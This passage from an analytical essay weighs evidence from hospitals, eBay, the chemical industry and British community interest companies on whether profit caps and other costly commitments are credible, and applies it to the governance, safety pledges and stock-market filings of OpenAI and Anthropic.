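But *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2023) explains that most hospitals convert after years of weak finances, often as a last resort to avoid closing. The buyer brings money and new managers as well as a profit motive. If the money improved care and the profit motive made it worse, a before-and-after comparison could show no change.

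#### Using state laws to isolate the effect

A later draft of the same paper, *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2025), tries to separate these effects. It follows 5,064 American hospitals that began as nonprofits, of which 509 converted between 1991 and 2019. About half of the states passed laws restricting such conversions, many in the late 1990s. Each state gets a score from 0 to 3, with one point each for requiring approval from the attorney general, approval from another agency, and a "certificate of need" (state permission for major investments or changes of ownership).

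Hospitals were less likely to convert in states with higher scores. A hospital's finances don't determine when its state changes the law, so the laws create differences in conversion that have little to do with how well each hospital was doing. The researchers use only those differences to estimate the effect of for-profit status. This works if the laws affect hospitals only by preventing conversions. In support of this, they show that the laws did not reduce hospital mergers in general, and that the link between laws and conversions held after they excluded states where anyone had lobbied over the change.

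They find that for-profit status led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms, which must treat people who can't pay. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, also spent less time in hospital. The hospitals became less likely to employ social workers, but added intensive-care beds for surgical patients, who are especially profitable. Nearby nonprofit hospitals then received more emergency patients and spent more on treating them.

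The direction of these results is more believable than their size. A fairly ordinary increase in a hospital's likelihood of being for-profit (one standard deviation) is estimated to cut emergency-room spending by $55,000 per bed, which is more than the roughly $40,000 the average hospital spends. The researchers suggest that their method picks out hospitals in serious financial trouble, where the effect might be unusually large.

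Patients also rated hospitals lower after conversion, but this simpler comparison doesn't use the state laws, so the hospitals' earlier decline could explain the result. Like Joynt's study, the paper found no effect on death rates. Together, the two studies suggest that profit has a clearer influence on which services a hospital offers than on whether patients survive. *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* supports the point about services. It examined more than 30 services at urban American hospitals from 1988 to 2000 and found that nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals specialised according to how profitable each service was. Differences in the hospitals' objectives explained this better than differences in their access to capital.

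According to the 2023 draft, the services hospitals cut after converting are ones that American nonprofits must provide to keep their federal tax exemption. Some of the good behaviour of nonprofit hospitals may therefore come from this requirement rather than from the limit on profit. A company that only caps its investors' returns takes on no such duty.

Second, only laws that gave officials a veto reduced conversions. The 2025 draft also tested four milder rules: advance notice to the attorney general, a non-binding recommendation, public notice or hearings, and monitoring afterwards. None had a measurable effect. On this evidence, California's right to advance notice of a change of control at OpenAI would discourage very little by itself.

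#### Hospitals that governments sold

Other studies look at hospitals that left government ownership. A review of 13 studies from high-income countries, led by Benjamin Goodair at Oxford, concluded that privatised hospitals usually deliver worse care (Medical Xpress, 2024). *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) covers 258 American privatisations and estimates that they led to about 920 additional deaths a year and saved local governments $694 million a year, or roughly $750,000 for each additional death.

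These effects are large but less relevant to a profit cap than they seem. A hospital that leaves government ownership gains private owners but also loses public funding and political oversight, so the studies can't show how much of the harm came from the pursuit of profit.

### Do buyers trust a seller who gives money away?

The nursing-home and hospital studies measure how organisations behave, but not whether people trust them more for giving up profit. *Charity as a substitute for reputation* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2012) tests both on eBay, where buyers pay before they see an item and so have to trust the seller to describe it honestly and send it. In 2003, eBay introduced Giving Works, a programme that let sellers pledge 10% to 100% of an item's price to a charity. A nonprofit partner collected the money automatically, so buyers could be sure the seller would pay.

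Many sellers listed the same item several times, with different donations or none. Elfenbein and colleagues found 22,610 such groups, containing about 162,500 listings by 5,015 sellers. Each group had the same seller, title and starting price, so any difference in the results probably came from the donation.

| Sellers and donation | Increase in chance of a sale | Increase in price |
|---|---|---|
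| All sellers, any donation | 10 percentage points | 4% |
| Least experienced quarter, any donation | 39 percentage points | 17% |
| Least experienced quarter, 10% donation | 12 percentage points | 4% |
| Least experienced quarter, 100% donation | 54 percentage points | 25% |

In the first two rows, "price" means the highest bid. About a third of all listings ended in a sale, so even the average increase of 10 points was substantial. The most experienced quarter of sellers gained less than a fourth as much as the least experienced, presumably because buyers could judge them by their past sales.

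The buyers' trust seems to have been justified. In a separate sample of more than 2.7 million sales, sellers who attached a donation to every listing had about 40% fewer unresolved disputes than sellers who rarely did so. Disputes followed about 1.1% of sales, so this is roughly four fewer per 1,000 sales.

#### Why dishonest sellers didn't copy them

In the researchers' model, charitable sellers always check that an item works, and opportunistic sellers don't. Suppose a working item is worth $100 to a buyer, an unchecked item fails 20% of the time, and 40% of the sellers who don't donate are opportunists. A buyer who chooses a non-donating seller has an 8% chance of getting a broken item, so she will pay $8 more to a seller who donates, even if she doesn't care about the charity.

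If the donation is $10 and buyers pay $8 more to sellers who donate, an opportunist would lose $2 by copying the charitable sellers. A charitable seller who values each donated dollar at 50 cents gives up only $5 to gain $8, so she donates. A profit cap would need to separate the two types in the same way. The separation fails if there are too many opportunists. If they made up 60% of the sellers who don't donate, buyers would pay $12 more to avoid them, and opportunists would donate too.

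Elfenbein and colleagues calculated that a seller who kept offering an item with a 10% donation until it sold would earn, after fees and the donation, about 94% of what she would have earned without donating. For the least experienced sellers the figure was 96%. So a seller who cared only about money from that sale would not have donated. But the researchers could not rule out that donating increased a seller's later earnings, since a new seller who sells more quickly also builds a good record more quickly.

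Buyers may also enjoy supporting charity. An earlier version of the research, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus's *Reputation, Altruism, and the Benefits of Seller Charity in an Online Marketplace*, found that charity listings by all sellers did better immediately after Hurricane Katrina, when people were thinking about disaster relief. That motive explains part of the higher prices, but not why inexperienced sellers gained so much more than others. The study is also limited to sellers who had tried a charity listing at least once, so it compares generous sellers with less generous ones, not with those who never gave.

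Some eBay sellers promised donations outside the Giving Works programme, where buyers couldn't check whether they paid. *Does cheap talk affect market outcomes?*, by Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, found that these listings were less likely to sell but fetched higher prices when they did. The sellers also had lower quality ratings than those whose donations buyers could verify. Buyers seem to have been partly right to discount these promises, but also partly fooled by them. A profit cap with secret terms is more like these promises than like a Giving Works donation.

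### What happens when nobody enforces the promise?

The American chemical industry relied on promises that outsiders could not check. The proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989, the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices covering pollution, safety and relations with local communities. All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt it.

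King and Lenox describe in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* how little the programme could enforce. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies had to work on reducing waste, but the programme didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. The association could expel members who persistently ignored the rules, but had never done so.

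Supporters of such programmes argue that embarrassment among peers, new professional norms and shared technical advice can still lead companies to improve. King and Lenox tested this by comparing companies inside and outside the programme. They concluded that opportunism could overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. However, companies chose whether to belong to the association, so some of the difference between members and non-members may predate the programme.

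King and Lenox argue that when all companies make the same promise, outsiders lose clues they might otherwise have used to tell careful companies from careless ones. They call this a "smoke screen". Careless companies have the most to gain from it, so the promise may attract them in particular. In a later paper, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which weakens each company's reason to do its part.

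The programme still earned praise. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie, a defender of Responsible Care, pointed out that the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development had recognised it as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. Yosie also said the industry had since replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. Lenox agreed that the industry had become cleaner over time, but credited mainly public pressure and more efficient production. This suggests that observers can reward a commitment for years without good evidence that it separates careful companies from careless ones.

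### What happens when the law sets the cap?

The British community interest company (CIC), introduced in 2005, is a closer comparison to OpenAI's structure. It trades like an ordinary business but must serve a community purpose. More than 8,000 CICs were on the public register by late 2013, according to Pioneers Post's *New rules could 'open the investment floodgates' for Community Interest Companies* (2013). Regulations limit what a CIC can pay investors, so its owners can't vote to remove the limits.

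Until October 2014, a community interest company could pay a shareholder annual dividends of no more than 20% of what she had paid for her shares, and it could distribute no more than 35% of its available profits in total. At 20% a year, an investor would need 500 years to receive 100 times her money, the cap that OpenAI set for investors in its first round.

An asset lock stops shareholders from getting around the dividend cap by closing the company and dividing up its wealth. ICAEW's *Community interest companies* explains that a CIC can't transfer its assets for less than they are worth, except to another asset-locked organisation or for the community's benefit. If the CIC closes, any remaining assets must go to another asset-locked organisation. ACCA's *Community interest companies* lists the limited exceptions for members, who may receive dividends and get back the capital they paid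 in.

The CIC cap reduces investors' returns as soon as there are profits to distribute, because at least 65% of those profits must stay in the company. Observers can therefore judge the sacrifice without guessing how likely the founders thought an extraordinary success was, as they have to with OpenAI.

#### How the cap affected investment

The same feature makes it harder to raise money. In *New dividend and performance related interest caps now in place* (2014), the CIC Regulator, the official who supervises these companies, described the 20% limit as complex and restrictive, and said it discouraged investment and stopped shareholders from sharing in a company's success.

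The 20% limit hurt founders who had paid little for their shares most. Suppose investors had paid £100,000 for their shares and the company had £200,000 of profit available. The 35% limit would have allowed £70,000 in dividends, but the 20% limit allowed only £20,000. With £40,000 of profit, the 35% limit would have allowed £14,000, so the 20% limit made no difference. The 20% limit mattered only when profit exceeded about 57% of what shareholders had paid in. Such a profit would be exceptional for a company whose investors had supplied a lot of capital, but a founder who had paid £100 for her shares could receive only £20 a year however well the company did.

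In February 2013, the CIC Association proposed tying the individual limit to the company's profits instead of to each investor's original stake. Civil Society's *CIC Association recommends changes to dividend cap* (2013) reports that the association also wanted to keep the 35% limit. The government removed the 20% individual limit from October 2014 and kept the 35% limit and the asset lock. It also raised the maximum interest rate on performance-related loans from 10% to 20%.

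The evidence that the cap reduced investment comes mostly from a consultation, in which people who wanted to invest or raise money had a reason to complain. Muckle LLP's *CIC Regulator favours reform of dividend and interest caps* (2014) mentions complaints that the asset lock also deterred investors. None of this evidence measures how much more money CICs would have raised without the limits. The number of registered CICs doesn't show whether the cap reduced investment either, because many have no shareholders and so pay no dividends.

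Britain loosened its cap for much the same reason as OpenAI did: investors wanted more. But the government consulted the public first, published the new terms, applied them to every CIC and still kept most of the profit out of investors' reach. People who relied on a company's CIC status could therefore learn what it meant without a leak or a lawsuit. Enforcement still depends on an official with limited resources. In the *Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2013* (2014), the CIC Regulator noted the strain on another charity watchdog as its workload grew and its resources shrank, and expected similar pressures.

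### Which results apply to an AI company?

The hospital finding about unprofitable services probably applies best to AI companies. Safety testing, like an emergency room, costs money and benefits many people who don't pay for it. If removing a limit on profit leads hospitals to cut such services, it could also lead an AI company to cut safety testing. But a high cap restricts investors far less than a ban on distributing profits does, so the modest advantage of nonprofit nursing homes probably overstates what such a cap would achieve.

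The eBay result depends on conditions that don't hold for AI companies. Buyers found out within days or weeks whether an item matched its description, and researchers could use millions of sales to confirm that generous sellers caused fewer disputes. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and outsiders can hardly check how carefully they do it.

The stakes in the eBay study were also much smaller. Half of the items sold for less than about $22, so a 10% donation usually cost a couple of dollars, and the extra trust it earned was worth less than that. An AI company might gain billions from being trusted, so deterring imitators would take a far larger sacrifice.

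The eBay study also suggests that a cap could become less useful to a company over time. Donations helped sellers most when they had no track record. A young AI company is in a similar position, but once it is well known it may have much less need for the trust that a cap brings. Its returns are also most likely to approach the limit at that stage, so keeping the cap would cost more while bringing less benefit. Even a company that adopted a cap sincerely would then face growing pressure to drop it.

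An industry-wide promise could be easier to keep when there are few companies. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that cooperation is easier in small groups, partly because a very large member may gain enough from the group's good reputation to contribute more than its share. A leading AI company might accept costly limits because a disaster at one laboratory could bring strict regulation for all of them. But Responsible Care suggests that the other companies could adopt the same language without changing much. Outsiders would find this even harder to notice in AI than in chemicals, where pollution can be measured.

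A strict cap is also more expensive for a company when few of its rivals have one. A British community interest company that runs a local service may need only modest sums from people who support its purpose, whereas OpenAI needed tens of billions of dollars from investors who could buy shares in uncapped competitors. A cap like the British one would be much better evidence of commitment than OpenAI's was, but a company that adopted it alone would probably struggle to remain one of the leading AI developers.

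Protection from investors also weakens the pressure on managers to perform well. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) found that nonprofit hospitals with poor financial results were half as likely as comparable for-profits to be taken over, and that their chief executives' pay and job security depended less on performance. If an AI company's directors don't answer to its investors, the investors will similarly find it harder to replace directors who manage the company badly, including those who are careless about safety.

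## What makes a costly commitment harder to undo?

Founders who want outsiders to believe in their profit cap can try to make it hard for themselves and their successors to remove. OpenAI's cap had few such protections. The company changed the terms in private, and most of the people who could have kept the cap stood to gain from its removal. The nonprofit gave up its old claim for shares that may have been worth much less. Each of these failures suggests a protection that a better cap would include, although every such protection makes a company harder to finance or run.

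### Six protections and what they cost

If a company publishes the full terms of its cap, including any annual increases, it can't quietly loosen them while keeping the same name and public trust. Outsiders can object to a change, though publication gives them no power to stop it. Publishing the terms also weakens the company in negotiations, because each new investor can see the best terms earlier investors obtained and ask for the same.

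The company can also require the consent of someone who gains nothing from removing the cap. An independent trustee without shares would qualify, but she might know little about the business and have little reason to study it. A charity entitled to the profits above the cap has more reason to, since it loses money if the company removes the cap without compensating it. But the charity needs directors who don't also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI's nonprofit shared nearly all of its directors with the company.

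A right to sue lets outsiders act when public officials are too busy or prefer to settle. Founders could include this right in the investment agreements and give it to donors, employees or a named charity. The company would then face more lawsuits, perhaps some from competitors who donated in order to sue. Limiting the right to organisations with no stake in a rival would reduce that danger. The agreements could also start the time limit for suing on the day the company publishes a change, so that donors don't lose their claims before they learn of the change.

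An asset lock stops owners from escaping the cap by selling the business or its technology to an uncapped company. Britain's community interest companies have one. The lock makes the owners' stakes harder to sell, and it could prevent a merger with a more careful rival unless the founders write in an exception. It can't stop staff from leaving to do the same work elsewhere, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023.

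#### A penalty that nobody has to sue for

An automatic penalty makes removing the cap expensive even if no one is willing to go to court. For example, the agreements could transfer a fixed block of shares to the charity on the day the company removes it.

In the earlier model, outsiders' trust is worth 10, and a cap that stays in place costs a profit-focused organisation 15. A penalty of 10 for removing the cap is enough to deter the organisation from adopting it insincerely, even if it is certain to remove the cap later, because it would lose at least as much as the trust is worth whether it kept the cap or removed it. A penalty of 5 would deter it only if the chance of removal were no more than 50%.

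A mission-committed organisation might also have to remove its cap because it can't raise money any other way. It would owe the same 10, but if its founders value each dollar in the charity's hands at 60 cents, they would count this as a loss of only 4. The timing is a bigger problem, since companies are most likely to drop a cap when they are short of money. Paying in shares avoids a cash crisis but leaves less of the company for the new investors it needs.

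#### Paying before success

If a company has to make some payments early, it can't escape them by removing its cap later. Suppose the profit-focused organisation has to pay 5 of the 15 in early instalments it can't recover, and has a 50% chance of escaping the other 10. This raises its expected cost from 7.5 to 10, which is just enough to deter it.

Early instalments can also deter a mission-committed organisation, because a young company often needs its cash badly. If every dollar paid early costs the company two dollars' worth of progress, the instalments cost it 10. Mission-committed founders value the resulting charitable spending at 3, so they lose 7, plus another 4 if they later pay the remaining 10. Their total loss of 11 is more than the trust is worth, so they would decline the cap. Giving the charity ordinary shares at the start would avoid using up cash, but would again leave the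 company with less to sell.

Galle (2013), in *Social Enterprise*, suggests another reason for paying the charity early. He considers a manager who works for profit until she reaches a cap and for charity after that. She has little reason to go much beyond the cap, so contributors can't know whether their money will ever help the charity. Giving the charity part of every dollar from the start removes this doubt.

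### Who could enforce a promise about safety?

A court can check whether an investor has received more than her cap, but it would struggle to decide whether an AI company had been careful enough. Tallarita explains that a more detailed contract would not solve this. A donor could forbid particular transactions, such as selling a nonprofit's technology to a for-profit firm or giving executives stock options, but no contract can specify whom the board should appoint as chief executive, when it should fire her, or how it should balance business against safety in an unforeseen situation. Tallarita adds that a company with too many fixed constraints could not compete in a fast-moving industry, and that some of them might be legally invalid.

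Directors therefore need discretion, but outsiders can't easily judge their character. Tallarita borrows an idea from James Madison, who wanted the American constitution to use officials' ambitions to check one another because he didn't expect them to act selflessly. An AI company would similarly give outsiders a personal reason to catch directors who strayed from the mission. Companies already use financial incentives to make outsiders serve their commercial goals. Tallarita hopes they can create similar incentives for safety, but admits that the problem may have no solution.

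A company could partly solve this problem by promising a large payment to anyone who proved that it had skipped a required safety review. That would cover lapses like those at OpenAI in 2023, but not a review done badly.

Galle is sceptical of the special legal forms that American states have created for social enterprises, firms that combine profit with a public purpose. They include the benefit corporation, which is closely related to the form that OpenAI and Anthropic use. If a firm's purpose is complicated, its investors have to worry that managers will do too little or too much for it, and Galle thinks an ordinary nonprofit usually handles such a purpose better. If the purpose is simple, such as paying a living wage, the firm can write it into a contract. But an owner may then sell to someone who doesn't care about the original bargain, and Galle finds that the new laws address this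 only superficially. He attributes the laws' popularity to states competing to attract federal tax money for local businesses.

Galle wrote before OpenAI existed, but his distinction between simple and complicated promises applies well to a profit cap. The cap is a simple promise, and its main weakness is that the owners may convert or sell the company. A promise to develop AI carefully is complicated, so keeping it still depends on the directors' judgement.

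Galle does support one alternative, proposed by the legal scholars Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean. Investors would hold convertible debt, a loan that can turn into shares, with terms that protect both them and the founders if the other side abandons the mission for profit. Brakman Reiser and Dean acknowledge that this would do little to control the firm's day-to-day behaviour.

### Other promises by AI companies

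Readers can use the same protections to judge promises that don't involve a cap. Researchers proposed one of the six promises below, the Windfall Clause, and OpenAI, Anthropic or Anthropic's founders made the other five.

| Promise | When keeping it is costly | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause: donate part of any extreme profits | After extraordinary success | Whoever the contract names | Costs nothing in most futures |
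| OpenAI's Charter: help a careful rival that is close to AGI | When a rival is about to win | OpenAI's own board | OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies |
| OpenAI's pledge of computing power for alignment research | At once, over four years | Nobody outside OpenAI | Outsiders couldn't measure it |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: independent trustees choose most directors | When the mission conflicts with profit | The trustees, through the board | Founders and employees together can overrule it |
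| Anthropic's founders: give away most of their wealth | When they transfer their shares | Probably nobody until then | They keep control of the company |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | When models improve faster than safeguards | Anthropic's own board | Anthropic could rewrite it |

The Windfall Clause has the most automatic payment, because nobody would have to decide whether a firm had become rich enough to share. Under the schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched in 2020, a firm whose profits reached 2% of world output would owe about 0.2% of world output, or roughly a tenth of its profits. The firm could still try to move its profits to an affiliate that hadn't signed, so the clause would also need something like an asset lock.

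OpenAI's 2018 Charter addresses safety more directly. In it, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Keeping this promise would be strong evidence of commitment, because OpenAI would be giving up its own attempt to build AGI first. The Charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. But OpenAI can dispute such an estimate or decide that the rival is not careful enough.

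In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, to be used over four years. On paper this was a well-designed promise, since it called for spending on safety research right away. However, the pledged amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2% of the new total.

Outsiders also had no way to check whether the team received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get enough. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered what it promised. When OpenAI disbanded the team, it said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research, but it did not separately explain the reported shortfall.

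#### The founders' wealth

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away most of what they own. An AI-generated summary published with The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* puts the pledge at 80% of their equity. Each founder holds between 241 million and 245 million shares, counting certain stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, which valued each founder's stake at about $20 billion. Giving away 80% would leave each founder with about $4 billion.

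Outsiders can estimate fairly easily how much the founders would give up, but the pledge is only a promise until the founders transfer the shares. They would also keep control of the company after the transfer, because their control comes from a special voting share that has no financial value. A founder who wanted influence much more than money could therefore make the pledge while giving up fairly little that they cared about.

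Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The stake would be worth about $55 billion at the company's offer-price valuation of $1.1 trillion. Shares the fund already owns are harder to take back than a promise of future profits. But they will carry no votes while the fund holds them, so the fund can't use them to defend the mission.

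#### The pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, points out that the policy had an escape clause from the start, which most people forgot. In version 2.0, published in October 2024, Anthropic replaced numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI developers' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in response.

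Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

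SaferAI's bad grade was a kind of penalty that required no lawsuit. But investors still valued Anthropic more highly each year, so the penalty was far too small to protect the pledge.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a new promise that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" in the safety of its systems (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). That promise is hard to reconcile with the company's prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as a commitment to admit outside evaluators, with any broader slowdown depending on the whole industry.

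Shareholders can sue a listed company over misleading statements that cost them money. That gives Amodei's promise slightly more force than an ordinary speech. But shareholders would be poor enforcers, because a broken safety promise might raise the share price.

### What the stock-market filings show about control

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American securities regulator. OpenAI announced the same step a week later, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Since then, only Anthropic has published its terms.

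Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In January 2026, the trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026).

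The trustees originally had little protection from investors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that they could do so without the trustees' consent. It adds that the Trust's own rules were enforceable by the company and by groups of large, long-standing stockholders. None of these parties represented the public, and most would gain if the company gave less weight to its mission and more to profit.

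The prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 describes a different balance of power. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

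Anthropic can't dilute the founders' share of the vote by selling more stock (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they can't dismiss Amodei themselves and would have to act through the directors they choose.

Outside investors therefore have much less power over the Trust than critics once feared. The founders have more because, according to thezvi, they can overrule the Trust if the employees agree. Employees vote on such questions through a special class of shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares each employee has pledged to charity.

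This is an unusual way to find enforcers who gain little from abandoning the mission. An employee doesn't gain when the shares she has pledged rise in price, but her chosen charity does, and she may own other shares that she intends to keep. The arrangement also gives the decisive votes to people who work for the founders, so it is less reassuring to anyone who doubts the founders.

The founders' control can end. If fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share and the employees' shares disappear, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the Trust would keep its right to choose most directors and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest.

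KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Anthropic has also planned for the possible end of the Trust's special share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share ended, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, but independent trustees would no longer choose most of them.

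Investors readily accepted these terms. Anthropic warned buyers that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission, and it still raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). This suggests that a company can bind itself on matters of control and still raise very large sums. It doesn't show that investors would have accepted a profit cap, because nothing in the structure limits what they may earn.

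OpenAI has slowed its plans to go public. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing as "ill-advised" given concerns about AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). While OpenAI's prospectus stays confidential, outsiders have to rely mainly on the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general to learn what powers the OpenAI Foundation has. A public prospectus would probably disclose the size of the Foundation's warrant, which should help outsiders judge what the Foundation received for giving up the profit cap.

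### The case against binding promises

The people who write a cap usually know little about what their company will need. Anthropic, which started in 2021, has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A limit that seemed generous at the start could leave a company unable to pay for research its mission requires.

For example, suppose founders set a permanent cap of 20x because they think their company has a 10% chance of success. An investor who would receive the full 20x if it succeeds expects to double her money, ignoring the time she has to wait. If the founders later discover that the chance is only 4%, she expects to get back 80 cents for each dollar and refuses to invest. Raising the cap to 50x would let her expect to double her money again. If they can't raise it, they may have to abandon the project, in which case the charity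 will receive nothing.

A company with a very strict profit cap could borrow instead of selling shares, but it could then come under pressure from its lenders. Galle points out that a nonprofit, which can't sell shares, has to accept conditions from its creditors that may limit its flexibility. He gives the example of a hospital whose creditors want it to collect more from patients than its managers would like.

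A company that binds itself alone may also lose staff, revenue and any influence over how the industry develops, while rivals that haven't bound themselves bring the technology to market just as quickly. Anthropic relied on this argument when it weakened its pledge to pause. The argument may well be right, but a profit-focused company could use it too, and would find it most useful when keeping a promise had become expensive.

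A company could avoid the problem by promising to pause only if its main rivals do the same, but this promise would be poor evidence of its motives. Suppose that pausing alongside its rivals would cost a company 8, and that it sees a 25% chance that they will all agree. Making the promise would then cost it 2 on average, so even a profit-focused company would do it to gain trust worth 10. The promise could still do more for safety than a unilateral one, because the leading companies would all slow down together if every one of them signed and someone could verify compliance.

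### Rules for changing the terms

Founders can also allow changes to the commitment but set the procedure in advance. A notice period is the mildest such rule. It gives opponents time to organise and causes the company only some delay and bad publicity, but the evidence from American hospitals suggests that notice alone does little.

A profit cap is harder to undo if loosening it requires an independent panel's consent, because the company would have to convince people outside it that looser terms would serve the mission. However, the company might choose a friendly panel, or a cautious panel might refuse a change the company badly needs.

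Anthropic's 2023 design offered a useful way to balance these risks. Stockholders would need a larger majority to change the Trust as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. A profit cap could also become harder to change over time, because founders learn a lot about their need for capital in the early years, and the temptation to remove the cap grows as returns approach it. But investors should not be the ones voting, because they have the most to gain from removing the cap.

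Compensating the charity for removing a profit cap can separate changes that help the company from changes that only move money to investors. Suppose a company is worth 100 with its cap, with investors' claims worth 60 and the charity's worth 40. If removing the cap made it easier to raise money and so increased the company's value to 150, the company could give the charity shares worth 40 and leave investors with 110. If removal added no value, investors would still have only 60 after compensating the charity, so they would have no reason to want it.

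The charity's claim is hard to value because most of its worth may come from unlikely but enormous successes. Founders could let the charity appoint the valuer or refuse any offer it considers too low. Charity directors who also sat on the company's board could not be trusted with either decision.

Even full compensation for removing a profit cap replaces only the money. If a company adopted the cap partly to discourage gambles on enormous profits, it would also need another restraint, such as the rule about safety decisions that OpenAI accepted in California, and someone willing to enforce it.
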